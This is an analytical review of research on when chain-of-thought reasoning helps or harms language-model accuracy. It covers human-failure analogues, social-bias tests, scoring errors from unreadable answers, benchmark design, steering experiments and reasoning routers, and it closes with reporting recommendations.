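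The poster's alternative explanation is that models have logical expertise that the human participants lacked. This would explain GPT-4o's gain but not Claude 3 Opus's loss. The clearest difference from people is that GPT-4o still did very well after explaining how a contradiction could be true.

### Tilting two glasses

Schwartz and Black (1999) showed people drawings of two glasses, one partly full, and asked how full the other should be for the water to reach both rims at the same angle of tilt. People were more accurate when they imagined tilting the glasses than when they reasoned in words.

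The problem also has an exact solution. For a rectangular glass of height H and width w, filled to a depth h of at least half its height, the water reaches the rim at an angle θ where

tan θ = 2(H − h) / w.

Setting the angles equal gives the depth for the second glass:

h₂ = H₂ − (w₂/w₁)(H₁ − h₁).

If the first glass is 2 units wide and 4 tall, with water 3 deep, a second glass of the same height but 4 wide needs water 2 deep (4 − 2 × 1 = 2).

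Liu and colleagues gave five models 100 such drawings, each with four marked levels to choose from. The models scored 35% to 42% when they answered directly and 31% to 40% when they used chain of thought. Guessing would score 25%. Chain of thought changed accuracy by between −8 points (InternVL2 Llama3 76B) and +2 points (GPT-4o), and none of the changes was significant.

But with only 100 questions, the standard error of a difference in accuracy is almost 7 points if the runs are independent. The experiment would usually fail to detect a loss of 10 points, so it is weak evidence that reasoning did not lower accuracy.

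The researchers suggest that models have no experience of moving a glass, and so have no useful physical intuition for verbal reasoning to displace. This is plausible, but the scores would look much the same if the models couldn't read the widths and heights from the drawings. Giving them the measurements as text would help separate the two explanations. If chain of thought then raised accuracy sharply, that would mean the main obstacle was reading the drawings.

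### Choosing an apartment

In Dijksterhuis's 2004 experiment on deliberation and distraction, people saw 48 statements about four apartments, one after another, before choosing the best. In the model version, Liu and colleagues described each apartment on 80 features, and all 320 statements stayed in the prompt. GPT-4o had rated each statement from −5 to 5 for its effect on an average tenant, and the correct choice was the apartment with the highest average rating.

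There were 100 problems at each of three levels of difficulty, set by how far the best apartment's average was ahead of the next. Each cell shows accuracy with direct answering, followed by the CoT effect in brackets:

| Model | Lead of 0.1–0.3 | Lead of 0.3–0.5 | Lead of 0.5–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% (+12) | 62% (+10) | 81% (+14) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% (+15) | 57% (+1) | 72% (+12) |
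| GPT-4o | 47% (−2) | 57% (−1) | 80% (+7) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42% (−36) | 44% (−39) | 43% (−23) |

Llama often failed to return an answer after reasoning, so its scores are poor evidence of how well it chose. The other three models did better with reasoning in seven of nine comparisons.

Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to a difference in memory, since people had to rely on a general impression while models could look back at every statement. However, the prompt also told the models how much the tenant liked or disliked each quality, which makes the task close to adding up 80 numbers for each apartment. A lead of 0.1 in the average is a lead of only 8 in the total, so careful addition matters. Chain of thought usually helps with arithmetic, which could explain the gains without the difference in memory.

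### How much was predicted in advance?

The paper gives its reasons before its results, and some of those reasons are real predictions. One could guess without running the apartment task that a model with every statement in its context wouldn't suffer from forgetting. The explanation of the logic results is weaker as a prediction because it depends on how badly models do without reasoning, which researchers have to measure first.

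Some of the predictions were also easier to disprove than others. Liu and colleagues predicted a loss in accuracy where models seemed to share the human limit, so a gain would have counted against them. Where the limit seemed not to apply to models, they predicted only that accuracy would "not necessarily reduce", which is compatible with both GPT-4o's 41-point gain and Gemini's 5-point loss on the same logic problems.

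The researchers acknowledge that adapting the tasks may also have removed the harm. They considered hiding some of the apartment statements to imitate forgetting, but had no reason to think this would work like human memory.

In a stricter test, psychologists who hadn't seen any model results would judge which human failures depend on a limit that models share, and other researchers would then run the experiments on the models.

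### The bootstrap test

Liu and colleagues also tested whether their approach finds losses more often than chance. They compared their 50 results with the 378 comparisons in the survey by Sprague and colleagues. They drew 50 of the 378 at random, calculated the average change in accuracy, and repeated this 100,000 times. No draw had as large an average drop as the 50 new results, and only 11 draws contained more losses of any size.

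These figures overstate the evidence because the 50 results come from only six tasks. Models that answer the same questions tend to gain or lose accuracy together, for example because a prompt is confusing. If results within a task had a correlation of 0.5, the 50 would be about as informative as 11 independent results. In addition, one of the 50 compares two different models, o1-preview and GPT-4o.

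The baseline also matters because the survey includes many mathematics tests, on which chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 28 points. Almost any set of tasks without mathematics would look bad by comparison. The 47 results that the paper reports as accuracies show an average loss of only 0.3 points. The other three come from the vehicle task, for which the paper mainly reports the number of passes through the list.

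Pooling all six tasks also hides a difference between them. Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered accuracy in 17 of 18 results on the three tasks where Liu and colleagues predicted it would, compared with 13 of 32 results on the other three.

Task averages are a better way to compare the results. Accuracy fell by an average of 2.6 points on the worst test in the survey, 7.8 points on the face task, and 6.3 points on the grammar task, leaving out the comparison with o1-preview. The two studies used different models, but the losses on the face and grammar tasks are unusually large, and neither the mathematics tests nor the repeated use of the same questions explains them.

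With only six tasks, it is hard to say how well the method would do on a seventh. The three tasks predicted to show losses appear to have the largest average losses. A random choice of three tasks from the six would match them 1 time in 20, so this is modest support for the predictions, much weaker than odds of 1 in 100,000 would give.

### Carrying the idea to social bias

Molly Apsel and Michael Jones tried to extend the parallel between human and model failures in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*. If models pick up stereotypes the same way they pick up artificial grammars, written reasoning should weaken those associations too.

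The test gives a model a list of words and asks it to put one of two names, such as "Ben" or "Julia", after each. The score is

bias = (share of career words given "Ben") + (share of family words given "Julia") − 1.

A model that gives "Ben" to 6 of 7 career words and "Julia" to 5 of 7 family words scores 0.57. Complete agreement with the stereotype scores 1, and an even split scores 0. These are the averages over 15 stereotypes, with 50 runs of each:

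| Models compared | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Claude's result is the best evidence of an effect because the researchers switched thinking on and off in one model, whereas GPT-4.1 and o3 are separate models. Llama's result hardly tests reasoning, because the researchers told it to think step by step but also not to include any additional text.

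Another experiment used words with no social meaning. "Cause" and "restore" are neutral in themselves, but "cause" often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "health". Without reasoning, the models as a group tended to match words like "cause" with unpleasant words and words like "restore" with pleasant ones. Reasoning made no significant difference for any model, though the associations were slightly stronger with reasoning in the GPT and Claude models.

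This counts against the idea that reasoning generally weakens knowledge of which words go together. Apsel and Jones suggest instead that reasoning brings out the values that developers trained into some models. That would also explain why the effect was large for well-known stereotypes, such as linking race with guilt, and absent for skin tone, where the words "light" and "dark" have many innocent uses. The explanation is reasonable, but they didn't analyse the models' reasoning to check it.

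### Losses that the human research did not suggest

Reasoning also lowers accuracy on tasks unlike any of the six human failures. In Senthil Kumar's experiments, thinking made Qwen3 and Hunyuan models more likely to break rules such as "use no commas". People busy planning an advertisement may also forget such a rule, but that would be a failure of attention, which the argument about language and generalisation doesn't cover.

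Checking a palindrome is an even clearer case, because a careful person would compare the letters one pair at a time. *SyntaxBench* reports that Qwen3.6-27B, given four demonstrations in the prompt, scored 95.2% on palindromes with thinking off and 88.6% with it on. The questions that the model got right only with thinking off outnumbered those it got right only with thinking on by about 27 to 1, and every answer was readable. The paper suggests that reasoning adds variation to the format of answers that the model already gets right.

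Some causes of model failures depend on how researchers set up a test. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* describes models that, on multiple-choice questions about beliefs, work backwards from the options and try to justify one of them. The research on humans gives no reason to expect this problem, which was reduced by making the models reason first and then match their conclusion to an option.

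Using human failures to predict model failures misses many cases where chain-of-thought lowers accuracy, as Liu and colleagues expected. Psychologists chose their tasks to learn about people and had no reason to study rerankers or output formats. Zheng and colleagues found consistent accuracy losses by choosing tasks with a hidden rule, without starting from human failures.

### Candidates, not explanations

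The human research is most useful as a list of tasks to try. It helped Liu and colleagues find large accuracy losses that ordinary benchmarks had not revealed, and using it takes little effort. Researchers still need to test each candidate task with and without reasoning on the model in question, especially since all the models in the original six experiments date from 2024.

The parallel with human failures has explained model failures poorly when researchers changed the task to test it. Chain-of-thought reasoning lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on faces more when descriptions could tell them apart, and its loss on the vehicles disappeared when the prompt told it to check the licence plates. These results would not be expected if putting the task into words caused the losses.

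The analogy experiment in *Skimming the Surface* (Lane and Schooler, 2004) would be a good next test. People read 16 short stories and then decided whether 8 new ones were analogous to any of them. Each new story shared its underlying structure with one earlier story and only surface details with another. People who thought aloud found fewer of the true analogies and chose more of the superficial matches.

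A model could do the same task with all the stories in its prompt. If reasoning in words draws models towards surface details, as it does people, chain of thought should lower accuracy. But a story's structure is easy to put into words, for instance "someone spares an enemy, who later repays the favour", so a model that reasons well should be more accurate with chain of thought. Testing a 2024 model and a current one, each with and without reasoning, would show whether any loss of accuracy persists as models get better at reasoning.

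## How prompts, scoring and training affect the measured loss

Even when the reasoning isn't at fault, measured accuracy can fall because the scoring software misreads the answer at the end of a long chain, or because the chain hits a length limit before the model answers. A loss can also come from a weakness that later models overcome, as seems to have happened with the ARC puzzles, which the best reasoning models of 2026 almost always solve.

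These explanations account for some published losses but not all. Test faults can also hide a loss, because any fault that lowers the score for direct answers makes chain of thought look better. On easy general questions, Qwen3 models did about as well with thinking on as with it off. But Qwen3.6-27B, a model from 2026, lost 6.6 points at recognising palindromes in a test where the scoring software could read every answer.

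### Answers the software can't read

Suppose the software can read a share v₁ of the chain-of-thought replies and a share v₀ of the direct ones, and counts the rest as wrong. If a₁ and a₀ are the accuracies among the readable replies, then

measured CoT effect = v₁·a₁ − v₀·a₀.

If direct and chain-of-thought replies are both right 80% of the time when readable, but the scoring software can read all the direct replies and only 90% of the chain-of-thought replies, and marks the rest wrong, measured accuracy is 8 points lower with chain of thought.

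Dropping the unreadable replies can bias the score, because models are more likely to reach the output limit on hard questions. A safer method is to calculate the score twice, counting every unreadable reply as wrong the first time and as right the second. Here that gives 72% and 82% with chain of thought, against 80% for direct answering. The effect could be anything from −8 to +2 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish a loss.

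Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, describe a scoring error in their own work. They had Claude Opus 4.6 reason about which of four topics a news story belonged to. Their software searched the reply for the topic names in a fixed order, starting with "world", so it counted passing uses of that word in the reasoning as the answer. Claude scored 27%. When they changed the software to check the last three lines first, the score rose to 86%. Without this change, a comparison with direct answers would probably have shown a very large loss from reasoning.

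Some of Basu and Chakraborty's other chain-of-thought scores also look too low. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36% on the same news task, and 42% on medical exam questions where Claude got 93%. They attribute these scores to wrong conclusions by the model, but someone should check a sample of the replies by hand.

The wording of the reasoning prompt can affect the measured loss as much as the choice of model. On sentences from film reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 did about as well with chain of thought as without it. When Basu and Chakraborty reworded the reasoning prompt to ask for the key signs of sentiment "one by one", accuracy on 100 reviews fell from 95% to 76%.

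Listing the signs separately may have led the model to misjudge their balance. But the software took the last sentiment word in the reply as the answer, so it could also have marked a correct verdict wrong when the list ended with a negative sign.

### A score of 3% on a two-way choice

Basu and Chakraborty also report some very large gains from reasoning. Kimi-K2.5, a large open model from 2026, classified 79% of the film reviews correctly with chain of thought and 3% without it. On GSM8K mathematics problems, it scored 96% with chain of thought and 2% without it.

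A model could get about 50% on the reviews by guessing "positive" or "negative", and the chance of getting three or fewer right out of 100 that way is less than one in a trillion trillion. A model that gave a valid label every time and was right only 3% of the time would have to be distinguishing positive reviews from negative ones, because reversing its answers would give 97%. Nearly all the replies therefore probably contained no label that the software could read.

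The researchers tested this possibility with three versions of the direct prompt, one of which had a system message telling the model to answer in exactly one word. Kimi scored 0% with all three on both tasks, and MiniMax-M2.5 scored 0 to 1% on the reviews. The researchers concluded that these models "genuinely cannot produce correct answers" without reasoning.

The check doesn't support that conclusion. Changing the wording shows whether the wording was the problem, but a score of 0% is even stronger evidence that the models weren't giving readable answers. The researchers needed to count the empty and unreadable replies.

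Another part of the same study suggests that Kimi can give a label when a short prompt asks for one. The researchers showed it a review with one sentence from its earlier reasoning and asked for the sentiment. It gave the same answer as before about 80% of the time. The sentence may have given the answer away, but Kimi evidently had no trouble replying in a readable form.

MiniMax's results support the same conclusion. A change in the model's ability can't explain why its direct score works out at about 21% in the main comparison but was only 0 to 1% in the follow-up. One of the three follow-up prompts had the same wording as the example given for the main comparison.

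One possible cause is that the models' built-in reasoning was on during the direct runs and used up a short output limit before they answered. The paper doesn't report the limit or whether built-in reasoning was off.

The mathematics scores also seem doubtful, though they are less obviously impossible, because a model that only guessed numbers would score close to zero. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that models with 8 and 7 billion parameters scored 9% and 20% on GSM8K when answering directly. It would be strange if Kimi, with a trillion parameters, could solve none of these problems.

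Kimi's 76-point difference on the reviews therefore can't be used to measure the effect of CoT. It would also distort an average over several models. If four models each lost 5 points and a fifth appeared to gain 76, the average would be a gain of about 11 points.

### Direct answers that contain reasoning

Turning thinking off removes the separate block of reasoning but doesn't stop a model from reasoning in its visible reply. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) includes a set of hard problems, such as mazes and competition mathematics. With thinking off, the Qwen3 models wrote an average of 1,400 to 2,200 tokens on these problems, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about 2,200. With thinking on, the figures were 12,000 to 14,000.

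The results on these problems compare shorter reasoning with longer reasoning. Qwen3-14B scored 14.0% with thinking off and 52.4% with it on, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 32.1% and 58.3%. The gain over an immediate answer is probably larger. On a task where reasoning lowers accuracy, the same comparison would make the loss look too small.

The researchers also chose the hard tasks because a small Qwen3 model with thinking on beat a much larger one with thinking off. This selection guaranteed large gains from thinking, so the gains don't show how often thinking helps on tasks in general.

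In a more serious case, DeepSeek-R1-32B still reasons in *SyntaxBench*'s "non-thinking" setting, but its reasoning tokens aren't counted. If the thinking and non-thinking settings differed only in whether those tokens were counted, their scores should have been about the same. But with four demonstrations in the prompt, the model found the longest string in a list 99.8% of the time in thinking mode and 43.3% of the time in non-thinking mode.

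The length limits may explain the gap. *SyntaxBench* allowed 8,192 tokens in thinking mode and 2,048 in non-thinking mode, so a model that kept reasoning could run out of tokens. In non-thinking mode, DeepSeek-R1-32B also got none of 400 questions on edit distance (the number of single-letter changes needed to turn one string into another) right, while Qwen3.5-2B, a far smaller model, got about a quarter right. As with Kimi, a score that low suggests missing answers.

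By contrast, the direct prompts that Mehrafarin and Konstas used produced about one token per question. Reporting the length of the replies is an easy way to show that they were direct. Some models can't be tested both with and without reasoning. Liu and colleagues, for example, couldn't turn off o1-preview's reasoning.

### Easy questions with thinking on and off

*OptimalThinkingBench* also has a set of easy questions, which is a good place to look for harm because direct answers leave little room for improvement. It contains 1,327 general questions and 133 simple mathematics problems. These are the results for five Qwen3 models, each with thinking off and on:

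| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | CoT effect | CoT effect on general questions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | +4.8 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | +2.2 | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.7% | 98.3% | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 97.9% | +1.6 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | +1.4 | +0.2 |

The researchers also divided the general questions by type of answer. The largest loss in accuracy was 1.1 points, for the 235B model on multiple-choice questions. They found little evidence that thinking significantly harms accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the easy set rose from 97.4% to 99.3% with thinking on.

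This is good evidence that thinking doesn't broadly lower accuracy on simple factual questions. It doesn't cover the tasks with the clearest losses, such as matching faces, ranking passages or following an instruction not to use commas.

A reader who looks only at the benchmark's main score could get the opposite impression. To discourage wasted computation, the score gives less credit to a correct answer the longer the model thinks. For a correct answer after T thinking tokens, the credit is approximately

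max(0, 1 − T/1000).

One score gives a correct answer less credit the more tokens it takes, with 0.6 for an answer after 400 tokens and nothing for one after 1,000 or more. Turning thinking on lowers Qwen3-8B's score from 95.8 to 16.3, even though its accuracy rises by 2.2 points. The score is a reasonable way to measure wasted tokens.

The reference answers may also slightly favour quick replies. Llama 4 Maverick wrote the general questions and their answers, and the researchers kept a question only if the model reproduced its reference answer in all eight attempts. The reference answer to an ambiguous question is therefore the one the model gives most readily.

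In one published example of overthinking, a model is asked which atmospheric layer protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. After long reasoning, it answers the stratosphere, because that contains the ozone layer. This answer is at least defensible, but it is scored as wrong because the reference answer is "ozone layer". In another example, a model first identifies Ariana Grande as the singer of "Thank U, Next", but repeatedly reconsiders and ends with a plainly wrong answer, Lady Gaga.

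### Did training weaken the direct mode?

Even when both modes use the same weights, training may have prepared the model better for one than the other. If learning to think made the model worse at answering directly, turning thinking on would look more helpful than it is.

*OptimalThinkingBench* compared Qwen3 with thinking off to the older Qwen 2.5 models, which have no thinking mode. On questions with a numerical answer, Qwen3-32B scored 2.8 points lower than Qwen 2.5 72B, and Qwen3-235B scored 2.1 points lower. The paper suggests that adding a thinking mode may have weakened direct answering.

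The evidence for this is weak. Qwen3-32B has less than half as many parameters as Qwen 2.5 72B, and the two generations differ in many ways besides the thinking mode. On questions with a short verbal answer, both Qwen3 models scored a point higher than Qwen 2.5 72B. Qwen3-8B matched Qwen 2.5 7B on numerical questions and scored 1.2 points higher on average.

Turning thinking on also recovers only 1.0 of the 2.8 points that Qwen3-32B lost on numerical questions. Its thinking mode is therefore weaker than the old model on these questions too, so damage to the direct mode alone can't explain the gap. For Qwen3-235B, thinking recovers 1.6 of the 2.1 points lost, which fits that explanation better.

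Jedidi and colleagues trained two versions of a passage reranker from the same base model and on the same examples, so their results give cleaner evidence. Even with its reasoning switched off, the version trained to reason ranked ordinary web search results less accurately than the version trained without reasoning. Training a model to reason can evidently make its direct answers less accurate, although the two versions were about equally accurate on harder searches.

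A weakened direct mode would make a measured loss from thinking more convincing and a measured gain less convincing, because the baseline would be too low. Researchers could determine whether the direct mode is weakened by training one copy of a model to answer directly and another to use both modes, with the same data and about the same amount of training.

### A loss that depends on the demonstrations

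*SyntaxBench* contains one of the clearest losses in a model from 2026. Its palindrome task asks whether a string reads the same forwards and backwards. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B on 800 strings, by the number of demonstrations in the prompt:

| Demonstrations | Thinking off | Thinking on | CoT effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.9% | 95.5% | +3.6 |
| 1 | 89.9% | 81.9% | −8.0 |
| 4 | 95.2% | 88.6% | −6.6 |

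Chain-of-thought reasoning lowers accuracy on palindromes when the prompt includes solved examples, but raises it when the prompt has none. The loss therefore can't be due to palindromes being unsuited to written reasoning.

In the published figures for four demonstrations, thinking made the model more likely to answer "no". It recognised 363 of the 400 real palindromes with thinking off but only 309 with it on. It rejected 399 of the 400 other strings with thinking off and all 400 with it on.

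Almost all the readable errors go in one direction, and the paper's explanation, that the answers varied in format, does not explain this well. The demonstrations apparently contained only questions and short answers, so they may instead have led the model to check the letters less thoroughly. Comparing the length of the model's reasoning with and without demonstrations would test this.

The demonstrations affected other models differently. With thinking on, DeepSeek-R1-32B fell from 95.0% with no demonstrations to 85.0% with four, while Gemma4-31B rose from 84.1% to 93.2%. A test with a fixed number of demonstrations would misrepresent at least one of these models.

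Qwen3.6-27B's other results show little sign of a general problem with character-level tasks. With four demonstrations, the effect of thinking on its accuracy in the other five tasks ranged from a loss of 3.0 points on edit distance (32.8% to 29.8%) to a gain of 2.0 points on counting characters (98.0% to 100%). Written reasoning can work on edit distance, since GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller reasoning model, scored 89.0% on that task.

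The largest models evaluated in *SyntaxBench* have about 32 billion parameters. The few comparisons of the same 2026 frontier model with thinking on and off mostly show gains from thinking. Thinking raised the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus models on Tang's common-sense questions and on classifying astronomical events. Nobody seems to have tested these models in both modes on the face, grammar or vehicle tasks.

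### Tests that always or never use reasoning

People often use a benchmark score to estimate what a model can do. If the test always uses chain of thought or never does, the estimate can be too low.

Never using chain of thought usually lowers accuracy more than always using it. On the 25 tasks that Mehrafarin and Konstas used, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B scored more than 20 points lower on average when they answered directly than when they used chain of thought. Chain of thought lowered accuracy on only a few tasks. Llama's accuracy fell by 10 points at picking a film similar to four others, and by 9 points at picking the funniest alteration of a name. Qwen's fell by 6 and 3 points on the same two tasks, and by 1 point at judging causes.

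By these figures, choosing the better method for each task would raise Llama's average by only about 0.8 points over always using chain of thought, and Qwen's by 0.4. But always using chain of thought could make the score for one particular ability 10 points too low.

Reporting the higher of two scores tends to overstate accuracy. If a model is equally accurate in both modes and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points, the higher score will be about 1.1 points too high on average. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the mode on one set of questions and measuring accuracy on another.

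Counting a question as solved if the model gets it right either with or without chain-of-thought would greatly overstate the model's ability. On yes/no questions, two independent random guesses include a right answer 75% of the time.

### What changing one internal state shows

Mehrafarin and Konstas changed a single internal state before the model replied, which raised the accuracy of direct answers above that of chain-of-thought answers. With this change, Llama and Qwen both averaged about 85%.

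To do this, they first had the model write a chain of thought and stored its internal state at each token. They then copied each stored state into the direct prompt and checked whether the model now gave the right answer. This worked for 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's. Let c⁺ be the average of the states that worked and c⁻ the average of those that didn't. The researchers turned the last state of the direct prompt to point in the direction

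d = c⁺ − 0.5·c⁻

and let the model answer.

With this change, Llama correctly answered 64% of the questions it had missed with both ordinary prompts, and Qwen 70%. On the tasks where chain of thought had lowered accuracy, accuracy rose to 22 to 36 points above direct answering.

The method built a separate direction for each question and used the correct answer to decide which states went into c⁺. On a multiple-choice question, those states may simply push the model towards the right letter. Turning the state towards c⁻ instead lowered accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen, so the method can also lead a model to wrong answers.

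A useful control would be to pick a wrong answer in advance and build a direction from the states that produce it. If that direction produced the wrong answer as often as the original direction produced the right one, the high accuracy would be weak evidence about what information the model had.

The arithmetic results are harder to explain as a push towards answering with a letter. On GSM8K, Llama wrote about 39 tokens, mostly bare calculations, and did about as well as with an ordinary 179-token chain of thought. This suggests that much of the usual text is unnecessary, though the model was still reasoning in writing.

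So far, the method works only on questions whose answers are already known. Averaging the directions within a task gave no better accuracy than the ordinary direct prompt, even on the questions the directions came from. Training a small model to predict the direction from the prompt gave no improvement either. The 85% therefore shows that direct prompting can miss abilities a model has, but it isn't a fair estimate of those abilities.

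### Choosing when to reason

A router is a program that decides for each question whether the model should think. *OptimalThinkingBench* tested one that labels questions as simple or complex. These are averages over four Qwen3 models:

| Method | Accuracy on easy questions | Accuracy on hard questions | Thinking tokens per easy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking always off | 94.5% | 13.7% | 0 |
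| Thinking always on | 97.0% | 45.9% | 1,544 |
| Trained router | 95.9% | 41.7% | 876 |
| "Oracle" router | 94.5% | 45.9% | 0 |

The "oracle" turns thinking off for the whole easy set and on for the whole hard set. It gets the best combined score because that score penalises thinking tokens. On accuracy alone, leaving thinking on matches or beats every other method on both sets. The trained router used 43% fewer thinking tokens on easy questions, but its accuracy fell by 1.1 points there and by 4.2 points on the hard ones.

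A router can therefore save computation on these questions, but it can recover almost no accuracy. It could raise accuracy only where each mode gets many questions right that the other gets wrong. A router would also gain little for Qwen3.6-27B on palindromes. The published accuracies and odds ratio imply that, with four demonstrations, the model got 55 strings right only with thinking off and 2 only with it on. Turning thinking off for the whole task recovers nearly all the lost accuracy, and choosing the right mode for every string would add only 0.25 points more.

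Developers can also train a model to think less. *OptimalThinkingBench* tested five such methods on two models, in six method-model pairings, and accuracy on hard problems fell in five of the six, by up to 13 points. The exception was AdaptThink, which rewards a model for skipping its reasoning when it can still answer correctly. It cut a 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's thinking on easy questions by 82% and raised its accuracy on hard problems from 23.6% to 25.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the easy ones by 0.7 points. On questions outside mathematics, it cut thinking by only 37%.

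A simpler method is to tell the model not to overthink. This cut Qwen3's thinking on easy questions by 23% with no change in accuracy, but lowered accuracy on hard questions by 1.1 points. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt for models that were already thinking made their reasoning about 10% longer without making them more accurate.

### What an evaluation should report

*SyntaxBench* recommends testing any model with a thinking switch in both modes on the same questions, and reporting the tokens and time used along with the accuracy. The report should also include the number of questions answered correctly in only one mode, which readers need to judge whether a difference could be due to chance. Basu and Chakraborty couldn't provide this count because they measured direct accuracy on 100 questions, and chain-of-thought accuracy on a larger set that left out replies with fewer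 than two steps.

Researchers should also publish the output limit for each mode, the share of replies that reached it, and the share the software couldn't read. For the direct condition, they should give the average length of the whole visible reply. If a score is well below guessing, they should read the raw replies before interpreting it.

Testing at least two wordings of each prompt would show whether a loss depends on the phrasing. Researchers should also run the test with and without demonstrations. *SyntaxBench* compared these two conditions and found that Qwen3.6-27B's loss on palindromes appeared only with demonstrations. On yes/no tasks, measuring accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and those whose correct answer is "no" shows whether thinking has made the model worse at telling them apart or only more inclined to say "no".
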